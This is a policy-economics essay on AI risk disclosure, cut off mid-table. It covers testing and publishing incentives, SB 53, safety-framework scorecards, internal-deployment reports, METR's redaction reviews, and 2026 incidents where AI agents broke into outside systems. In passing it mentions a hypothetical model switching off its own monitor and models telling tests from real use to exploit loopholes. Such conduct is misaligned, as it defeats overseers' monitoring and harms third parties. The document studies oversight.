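Suppose that publishing is free again, but only half of developers have tested their models, and a developer that hasn't tested has no way to prove it. Tested developers with risks above *t* stay silent. For every 100 developers, the silent group now contains 50 untested ones, with an average risk of 50, and (100 − *t*)/2 tested ones, with an average risk of (100 + *t*)/2. A tested developer at the threshold is indifferent when outsiders believe that a silent developer's risk is *t*:

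*t* = [50 × 50 + (100 − *t*)/2 × (100 + *t*)/2] / [50 + (100 − *t*)/2]

*t*² − 400*t* + 20,000 = 0

*t* = 200 − √20,000 ≈ 58.6

About 41 percent of the tested developers stay silent. Outsiders value a silent developer with a risk of 95 at 41.4, instead of the 5 it would get by disclosing, because most silent developers really are untested. This lowers the value of the untested developers, since outsiders assume that their risk is 58.6 when it averages 50.

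The effect shrinks slowly as testing spreads. If one developer in ten is untested, tested developers with results above about 76 stay silent, and if one in a hundred is untested, those with results above about 91 still do. So even a few untested developers allow the others to hide the most dangerous results, which the public most needs.

This seems close to the real situation. The *Transparency Index* found in late 2025 that only 4 of 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. If one of the other nine publishes no results, an outsider may not know whether it ran the tests.

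### What each duty changes

A duty to test prevents a silent developer from passing for one that hasn't tested. If publishing is free, outsiders will then take silence as a sign of bad results, so developers publish even though no law requires them to. This process is called unravelling. But a duty to test doesn't affect developers that stay silent because publishing is expensive, since they have already tested.

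A duty to publish forces those developers to disclose their results. The duty is harder to enforce when some companies haven't run the test, because a developer with a risk of 95 can claim that it hasn't either. Someone with access to the company's files has to check whether it did.

Confidential reporting does less harm than public disclosure, because competitors and attackers never see the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers describe hazardous incidents to government without revealing a model's architecture, training methods or data, and that they give some findings only to the agencies that need them. California's confidential reports to Cal OES are a version of this. The government learns more, but the public's beliefs don't change unless officials publish something or visibly act.

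| Duty | Publishing costs 10, all developers tested | Publishing is free, half of developers untested |
|---|---|---|
| None | Developers above 80 stay silent | Tested developers above 58.6 stay silent |
| To test | No change | All publish |
| To publish any results | All publish, and each pays 10 | Tested developers publish, if someone can check who tested |
| To report any results in confidence | Government learns every risk; the public learns nothing new | Government learns the results, if someone can check who tested; the public learns nothing new |

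A duty to publish without a duty to test removes an important reason to test. When publication is voluntary, a developer that tests can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. In the example where half are untested, a developer that tests has a 59 percent chance of a result worth publishing, with an average value of 70.7, and a 41 percent chance of staying silent and being valued at 41.4. Its average is 58.6, against 41.4 for a developer that doesn't test, so the test is worth about 17 points.

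Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every test result, and officials can enforce this. Outsiders then know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, so they value it at 50. A developer that tests can also expect a value of 50 on average, so it gains nothing by testing. If the test costs money, or if staff suspect the result will be bad, the developer does better not to test.

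SB 53 is exposed to this problem, because it leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

### Liability for knowing and liability for leaving out

Lawsuits can strengthen a developer's incentive not to test. If a model contributes to a disaster, a plaintiff's lawyer can use an internal test to show that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. When the expected legal cost of knowing exceeds the 17 points gained from a test, the developer does better not to test, even if it could keep a bad result quiet.

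Few frontier developers could avoid testing altogether, because they need many of the same tests to improve their products and a court may find it negligent not to have tested. The incentive more likely affects how thoroughly they investigate and what they write down. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, could skip the trial with beginners, or run it and ask the safety team not to record a conclusion. There would then be no written "probably" to compare with the published card.

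*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, raises the related problem of a developer, evaluator or public body that discloses a danger before anyone has a fix. Participants suggested safe harbors for those who report in good faith. Without this protection, according to the report, people may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. But if a safe harbor is too broad, a company can report a danger, do little about it and escape paying for the harm.

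Liability can also make companies disclose too much. Grossman describes how this happens under a broad duty to disclose everything material. After something goes wrong, buyers can sue and claim that the seller left out a relevant fact. The seller foresees this and discloses an enormous amount in advance, much of it irrelevant. Readers then have to work harder, and the disclosure may no longer distinguish good sellers from bad ones.

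In the running example, every developer might write that its model "could contribute to a catastrophe". The sentence is true whether the risk is 5 or 95, so outsiders go on estimating it at 50, as they would if every company were silent. Company filings provide some evidence of this pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that the AI risks companies disclose follow the risks people attribute to AI in general more closely than they follow the companies' own incidents. This could reflect lawyers' caution or a sincere view that a new technology exposes every company to the same dangers.

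A company that fears liability for what it knew will investigate risks less and so have less to disclose, while one that fears liability for omissions will list more risks. In both cases, readers still don't get the company's own estimate of the danger.

### Why the words are vague

So far the developer could prove its risk to outsiders. It can do this with some facts about Heron, such as the 14 steps that beginners completed with the model's help. It cannot prove the safety team's judgement that Heron would "probably be of real help" to an attacker. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such statements can convey. (They made errors in the proof, but Kono and Kandori (2021) confirmed the theorem in a corrigendum.)

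A speaker who wants listeners to hold the same belief whatever the truth is can convey nothing to them about a single number. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives this as a case in which listeners rightly ignore every message. The developer in the earlier examples is such a speaker, since it always wants outsiders to believe that the risk is as low as possible. It can communicate with them only if its interests overlap with theirs.

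Suppose the developer wants outsiders to believe the risk is 10 points lower than it is, but no lower, perhaps because customers who badly underestimate the danger might cause an accident. Exact numbers still aren't credible. If outsiders believed them, a developer that knew the risk was 40 would say 30. Outsiders would learn to add 10, and the developer would respond by subtracting more.

A choice between two broad statements, "low" and "high", can be credible. If developers below some cut-off *t* say "low", outsiders who hear it believe *t*/2, and outsiders who hear "high" believe (*t* + 100)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off wants them to believe *t* − 10. It is indifferent between the two statements if its preferred belief lies halfway between the two actual ones:

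*t* − 10 = *t*/2 + 25

*t* = 70

Developers with risks of 5 and 65 both say "low", and outsiders estimate each one's risk at 35. If the developer wants outsiders to underestimate the risk by 5 points, it can credibly make three different statements, with cut-offs at about 53 and 87. The most reassuring of the three covers the widest range of risks, so it is the least informative. If the developer wants outsiders to underestimate the risk by 25 points or more, no statement is credible. A developer can therefore be more precise when its interests are closer to those of outsiders.

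This is one explanation of softening. Developers with quite different private estimates can all say "We cannot rule out that Heron offers some assistance", just as they can all use the broad statement "low". In the model, outsiders know this and correct for it, so on average nobody is fooled. The harm comes when readers take the words at face value, which members of the public are more likely to do than specialists who have read many system cards.

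Comparisons can be more credible than absolute claims. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale and doesn't mind which good the buyer takes. The seller can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, people might believe a developer that says its model is more dangerous in cyberattacks than in biology, even if they wouldn't believe its estimate of either risk. This works only if the developer doesn't care which of the two risks worries people more. Wolitzky also doubts that such results hold when the speaker's preferences change slightly.

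### Why an agency might keep quiet

A government agency that tests models may withhold its results even though it has no product to sell. Unravelling depends on sellers who gain by disclosing. A safe developer publishes to raise its own value, but the agency gains nothing comparable when outsiders learn that one model is safer than another. If publishing has any drawback for the agency, it will publish only when it cares enough about informing the public or when the law requires it.

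At least four costs are plausible:

- **Political displeasure.** An alarming report can embarrass a government that has promised growth from AI, and the same government sets the agency's budget and appoints its head.
- **Market reaction.** A finding can wipe billions off a company's share price within hours. If it proves wrong, everyone knows whom to blame, while few people will ever hear of a warning that the agency decided not to give.
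- **Lost cooperation.** US developers give federal testers access voluntarily and can stop.
- **Help to attackers.** A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions.

The theory does not show how large these drawbacks of disclosure are, though there is some informed opinion about one of them, lost cooperation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside assessors inside companies, suggests that developers may be more willing to host them if less of the work becomes public. As one option, it discusses letting the developer block publication of the findings while still requiring disclosure that the review took place, along with its purpose and dates.

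Even if a developer can block the report of a review, the public benefits from knowing that the review took place. The developer can no longer pretend that its system was never tested, and readers will suspect that a blocked report was unfavorable. An agency could give the public the same information by announcing every evaluation it completes. Without such a rule, it may prefer to publish nothing, because if it published only reassuring reports, markets would soon treat its silence as bad news.

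Agencies use cheap talk too. An agency that fears a panic will prefer calm wording, and one that wants a larger budget may prefer alarm. Readers can learn more from a developer and an agency together than from either alone if the two want different things and can contradict each other. An agency that depends on the developer's goodwill has less reason to contradict it. Legal powers of access, like those the European Commission has, reduce this dependence, but they don't make contradicting the developer any easier politically.

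### Where AI doesn't fit the models

An estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to verify than a count of apples. It is a forecast built from many tests, and nobody can check it easily, before or after release. A year without a disaster is only weak evidence about whether the chance was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

Grossman's remedy for qualities that buyers cannot check is a warranty. A carmaker that knows its cars are reliable can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a carmaker that refuses. Warranties don't work well for catastrophes. A developer with a little over $500 million in yearly revenue could not pay for damage at California's $1 billion threshold. Most victims would not be its customers, so they would have no warranty to claim under.

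A developer that runs many tests can also choose which results to report. Milgrom considers a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only a few of them. The salesman reports the most favorable few, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything missing is no better than the worst result reported. If Heron's developer ran twenty tests and its card summarizes five, the reader should assume that the other fifteen results are no better than the worst of those five, but can do so only if they know that twenty tests were run.

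The developer may also be unsure. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. When the result is bad, the seller says nothing, and buyers think the test may have been inconclusive. If every AI developer tests but half of the tests reveal nothing, and companies can keep those tests secret, the threshold is again 58.6, even with a duty to test. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to publish inconclusive tests too.

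The models also assume that a company cares only about its current value and that bad news always lowers that value. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candor or fear being sued for delay. An AI developer may have a further reason to disclose, because a dangerous capability is also evidence of a powerful AI model. A test in which an AI model breaks into a simulated network frightens some readers but impresses some potential customers. So we can't predict from theory alone which results a developer will want to hide.

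### Does mandated disclosure work?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails, drawing on fields including mortgages, medical consent and online contracts. For a mandate to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to supply it in a usable form, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it well. The mandate fails if any of these steps does, and most people lack the time and expertise to do their part. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that legislators keep passing such mandates because they cost the state little and offend few people, and that the mandates can then take the place of stronger protection.

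Much of this applies to AI. Few members of the public will read a hundred-page system card, and fewer could tell whether its biology tests were any good. Mandates may also change what companies say voluntarily, a problem Dye studied for financial reports in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986). A developer that used to publish more than the law now requires may cut its reports to the legal minimum.

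Grossman was skeptical of disclosure laws but saw a use for them when buyers don't know what to ask. A house can have so many defects that a buyer could not list them all, so it is cheaper to make the seller reveal the ones he knows about. Frontier models are a clear case. Before reading about Heron's four months of internal use, hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether the model had switched off its own monitor.

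Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared a range of disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that some work. The successful ones gave people information when and where they made a decision, in a form they could use. Companies then noticed how people responded and had a reason to improve. In Los Angeles County, for example, restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. A diner who sees a C can eat somewhere else, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. Color-coded terrorism alerts, which the book counts among the failures, warned Americans of a threat but gave them no instructions.

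Diners can protect themselves by avoiding a restaurant with a dirty kitchen, but customers who switch to a safer AI model are still exposed to catastrophic risk from the dangerous one. Most of the people who might die in an AI-enabled epidemic are not choosing between models at all. The readers who can make use of a disclosure are therefore more likely to be regulators, insurers and large corporate customers, who can refuse approval, cover or a contract. *Embedded Assessments* suggests that a standard rating could help readers compare developers, if the assessments are similar enough in scope and method. On Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions, a report to the EU's AI Office is more likely to change what a developer does than the same report to Cal OES, because the European Commission can restrict a model and Cal OES cannot.

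## Audits of published safety frameworks and system cards

Safety frameworks and system cards are public, so outsiders can score them without a company's permission. Three groups have done this for most of the leading developers. They give nearly every developer a low score, but they assess different things and sometimes rank the same companies differently.

### Three scorecards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. Its 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the people who make the decisions. A framework gets between 0 percent (no mention) and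 100 percent (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The standard is deliberately demanding, and a young industry would be expected to fall short of it. But a company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores. The 54 percent figure needs some caution, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best answer came from a company outside the five most advanced developers. Such companies may promise more freely because fewer people will hold them to it. The study discloses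 that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the United Arab Emirates company that came third.

Six other companies that made the same promise in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had published no framework at all.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which include training data, computing power and environmental impact as well as risks. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

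The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much more secretive companies have become. The researchers made several indicators harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and they scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would be about 45. Participation may also have affected the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted reports on themselves, while the researchers compiled the other six. The models scored, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, are now old.

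The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent of the three, was published in July and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six domains. They worked from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts chose how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades, and no company scored above a C+.

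| | Stelling and colleagues | *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Promises in safety frameworks | Information about a company's main model | Safety practices as a whole |
| Companies | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| Criteria | 65 | 100 | 37 |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, C+ |
| Typical | Median 18% | Average 40 | Five of nine between D- and C |
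| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C in the institute's index, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. (One sentence of the index gives OpenAI a C+, but its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for that grade.)

The index also has an "information sharing" domain, in which Anthropic's B+ is the best grade. A company could lose marks in this domain even if it disclosed everything it knows about its models, because one of the ten indicators is whether it answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organized.

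Audits rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently depending on what they count. Stelling and colleagues count only the commitments in each company's framework, and they put Meta slightly ahead, at 21 percent to 20, because Google DeepMind's commitments are full of phrases like "if deemed necessary". The institute also counts research and testing, and puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

None of the three tests whether a company complies with SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice. The institute gave its experts a summary of the relevant legal provisions as background, not as a grading standard. Neither an F nor a C+ therefore shows whether a company is obeying the laws that apply to it or following its own framework.

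### Anthropic's framework as an example

Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), an overall score of 34 percent. This is the rounded average of its scores for identifying risks (26 percent), analyzing them (21 percent), treating them (41 percent) and governance (49 percent).

Anthropic scored highest on one narrower measure, the transparency of test results, with 77 percent. In its framework, Anthropic promised to give summaries of results to the public and to staff, and fuller reports to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. It also promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its standard safeguards.

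The measure also asks whether a company promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. All twelve companies scored 0 on that. The published totals suggest that this question counts for about 15 percent of the measure and the sharing of results for the other 85. If Anthropic scored 90 percent on sharing, the total would be

0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 0 = 76.5,

which rounds to 77. The same weights reproduce the scores of OpenAI (64) and Google DeepMind (43).

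Anthropic did much worse on risk analysis, with 21 percent. These criteria cover how much risk a company will accept, what test results would show that a model is near that limit, and how good the safeguards must then be. Anthropic got 50 percent for describing its capability thresholds in words. But it scored below 10 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and it gave no measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. It had not yet specified what security its most dangerous future models would need. Anthropic also wrote in the framework that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the government to act.

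Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, had adopted the framework with these scores. The public would get a summary of the trial in which beginners completed 14 of 20 steps toward a dangerous pathogen. But nobody outside the company could tell whether 14 was too many, because the framework sets no limit on acceptable risk. The company could have released Heron and said it had followed its policy whether beginners completed 10, 14 or 18 steps.

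Anthropic has since replaced the document with version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, which drops the promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards are inadequate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so a developer that paused alone would just fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds regular risk reports, with sections on redactions and external review.

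The institute's experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the best of the nine, but recommended that Anthropic restore its promise to pause. One expert thought the company's retreat had weakened frameworks across the industry. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 34 percent is best read as a score for a document no longer in force.

### When promises become vaguer

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both lost marks.

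xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies. In the final version of August, the company only "may" notify law enforcement, and there is no commitment to outside tests of safeguards. The draft also set specific limits on capabilities, which the final version leaves out. Grok 4, a model xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's limits for cyberattacks.

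Google DeepMind made similar changes to its framework in September 2025. The previous version set one threshold at a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces three named internal councils that could review decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and it lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models.

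Neither company clearly explained these changes. They may have learned that the old limits were badly chosen, or they may have changed only the document and not their practice. Anthropic arguably retreated further when it removed its pause commitment, but it published its reasoning at length, so outsiders can dispute that reasoning.

Fear of SB 53's fines for breaking a framework explains at most part of the vaguer wording, since both revisions came months before the law took effect. Companies may simply not want to be bound when they don't know what their next model will do.

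### What a score can and cannot show

An audit of published documents can establish whether a statement is there, how detailed it is and when it appeared, but not whether it is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little.

Scoring companies on their published frameworks underrates a company that tests carefully but writes a short framework, and overrates one that promises a great deal and doesn't follow through. Stelling and colleagues give a company credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. They publish the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so readers can check the scoring but not whether the companies do what they say.

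Even an honest and complete system card can be wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. Comparing the card with the company's internal files would not reveal such an error, because the card would match what the company believes.

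### Late and missing system cards

The timing of a system card is easier to check than its content, because anyone can compare the card's date with the model's release date. Three cases from 2025 drew particular attention.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its term for a system card, until mid-April. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

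OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was a reasonable description of the model's abilities, since OpenAI already offered stronger models. It also meant that OpenAI alone decided which of its models were important enough to document.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing test results, and published one in August. Researchers at rival companies criticized the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. For those weeks, outsiders were in the position that Dye's theory describes, with no way to tell bad results from no tests.

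SB 53 would settle only some of these disputes. It requires a report by the time a model is released, so calling a public release "experimental" would probably not excuse a three-week delay. Whether a model like GPT-4.1 needs a report depends on how much computing power was used to train it, which companies seldom disclose. Outsiders who suspect that a required report is missing may therefore be unable to show that the law required it.

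By 2026 the leading developers were publishing cards fairly regularly, and the more important gaps were in what the cards covered. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. The most informative item in Heron's file, the comparison of beginners with and without the model, was therefore unavailable for any of the real flagship models in the index. Almost none of the companies had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI was the only one to say how outside testing related to internal use, and it said outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". Disclosing this exposed OpenAI to criticism that other companies avoided by saying nothing.

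### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards at that level, including protection against the model acting against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those protections and so violated the law.

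OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the disputed safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and said its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. Critics answered that a company should not resolve an ambiguity in its own favor after the fact.

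An outside group could make the complaint because the system card disclosed most of the facts in dispute, including the High rating and OpenAI's interpretation. A company that had rated the model lower or explained less would have been harder to accuse.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns cyberattacks by the company's agents and doesn't resolve how to read the framework. Until a court or the attorney general settles that question, other developers can't be sure how strictly California will hold them to the wording of their own frameworks.

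### What developers could report about internal use

System cards appear when a model is released, so they are badly suited to risks that arise earlier, while only the company's staff are using it. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of these risks but says little about what they must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, from April 2026, proposes what to include. It covers models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can also use them.

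The paper divides the information into four categories and, for each, considers what could go wrong if a developer disclosed it.

| Category | What the developer would report | Main risks of disclosure | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of programming and AI research; share of internal computing they use | Competitors learn about research plans and may speed up their own | Publish after a short delay or in general terms; give exact figures to regulators |
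| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to training code an expert reviews | Competitors copy working methods; bad publicity | Publish a broad summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safeguards | How staff monitor the models; how they have tried to defeat the monitoring; results of tests for misaligned behavior | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to avoid the monitoring | Describe training methods openly; share details of monitoring through secure channels |
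| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; what staff do when a model misbehaves; how often they review the rules | Weak procedures become public; competitors use them to excuse their own | Publish a summary; let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Some of this information is already public. Anthropic has said that it tested its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before wide internal use, and that its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from the model. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal programming agents. These examples make it harder for other companies to argue that all such disclosure is dangerous, though companies will tend to volunteer the facts least likely to harm them.

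If a developer can't report everything, the paper would give priority to four items: the worrying behavior the developer watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ in capability from its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last is perhaps the most useful, because readers can track it over time. If the share fell from 90 percent to 20 percent in a year, readers would know, whatever the company said about safety, that it was relying much more on its models.

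The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. These reports would cover work not tied to a particular release, which system cards tend to omit. A report could be short if little had changed. At least one report would have been due during Heron's four months of internal use before release. Whether it mentioned that Heron had switched off its monitor would have depended on when this happened and whether the company chose to include incidents. The paper encourages including them but does not make this one of its four priorities.

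Outsiders would find it hard to verify the reports, a weakness of the proposal that the paper acknowledges. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This seems too optimistic. A written record makes false statements riskier, but it does much less to deter omissions, which give a future investigator nothing to quote. The paper also cites a concern from the nonprofit METR that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, which is the incentive not to test that economic theory predicts.

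Confidential reporting also solves less than it may seem to, because developers with poor practices have reason to hide them from the regulator too. The paper responds that companies benefit from finding problems before they grow, but this is true of responsible companies, which least need a reporting rule.

### Checking what has been blacked out

Most of these proposals rely on companies publishing a summary or a redacted report and giving the full version to someone else. A reader of the redacted version can't tell whether the company removed a paragraph because it would help an attacker or because it would embarrass the company. SB 53 requires companies to justify their redactions, but they write the justifications themselves.

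One solution is for an outsider to read both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR did this for Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which assesses whether a model might secretly undermine the company's work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that Anthropic also shared existing internal materials and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disagreed with parts of the argument.

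Unlike ordinary readers, a reviewer with this access can check whether the missing passages are of the kind the company says they are, and whether the conclusion still holds once they are restored. The reviewer can also compare the report's claims with documents that staff wrote for their own use, before they were thinking about publication.

METR has also tested safeguards directly. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. He found several weaknesses that a review of documents would not have revealed, because Anthropic didn't know about them.

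But such a reviewer sees mainly what the company gives it. METR could confirm that Anthropic's claims matched the materials it received, but could not be certain that it had received everything relevant. Rein's tests also covered only a subset of the monitoring. Access to the full text cannot settle whether "very low" is correct. METR's agreement makes the estimate more credible, but it is still a forecast about an event that has never happened.

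The reviewer's independence matters as much as its access. The institute notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers and that other companies say little about whether testers may publish freely. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0 on promising not to interfere with outside findings. A reviewer who finds an unjustified redaction may therefore be unable to tell anyone unless the contract guarantees the right to publish at least a short statement on whether the redactions were reasonable.

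In 2026 METR extended its work to several companies at once, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each giving it access to their most capable internal models for a joint report on the risks of internal use. Comparing companies could make redactions easier to judge. If three companies were willing to publish how often humans review their training code and the fourth called the figure a trade secret, METR would have good reason to doubt that claim.

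## What the incidents of 2026 show about reporting

In 2026 several developers learned that their AI agents (models that use software to carry out long tasks on their own) had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Unlike system cards, these incidents sometimes let outsiders compare what a company announced with what it knew, because the victim, a journalist or a prosecutor may have separate evidence of what happened and when.

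### The cases and their dates

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers during an internal cybersecurity test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), from the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The models interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

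Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic's Claude models also entered the systems of three outside organizations. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta's systems got into outside networks too, and Google confirmed a similar incident after a press report.

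In the table, a dash marks a date missing from these accounts. All dates are in 2026.

| Case | Event | Company knew | Affected party told | Public disclosure | First to disclose | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July; irregular activity since May | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days |
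| OpenAI: German website | May | — | — | 4 September | Reuters | 96 to 126 days |
| OpenAI: Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal | June | — | — | By 16 November | — | No more than 168 days |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | — | — | Week of 21 September | OpenAI | — |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic | 91 to 120 days for the earliest tests |
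| Meta: outside organizations | — | — | — | Late July or early August | Meta | — |
| Google | — | — | — | — | The press | — |

Without knowing when a company first learned of an incident, nobody can tell whether the company concealed it or was slow to detect it. The German case took at least 96 days to become public, and Reuters reported it first, but OpenAI may not have known about it in May. On 1 October, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had notified affected organizations but did not say when it had done so.

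The Hugging Face case is the most fully documented. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It made this public the next day, which was within California's 15-day deadline, New York's 72-hour deadline and California's proposed 48-hour deadline, though none of them applied.

Most of the delay came before 20 July. OpenAI found out nine days after the attack began, and Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, at least 50 days before 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Legal deadlines run from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report an incident long after it begins and still meet the deadline.

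Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. California alleges that Hugging Face told OpenAI. According to a heading in OpenAI's report, the company detected "the unexpected model behavior" itself. The timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August, is consistent with both accounts. In Willison's account, an internal investigation led OpenAI to ask Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI then realized that its own agents were the attackers.

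Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta made one at about the same time as Anthropic. Perhaps OpenAI's announcement prompted both companies to search their own records. Or they may have already known about their incidents and found it less damaging to disclose them once another company had received the worst of the publicity. The first explanation reflects better on the companies, but both suggest that the timing of the announcements depended on more than when the incidents happened.

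### Applying SB 53 to the Hugging Face attack

On 10 August, a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the facts that later became public with the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | How the attack compares | Reportable? |
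|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
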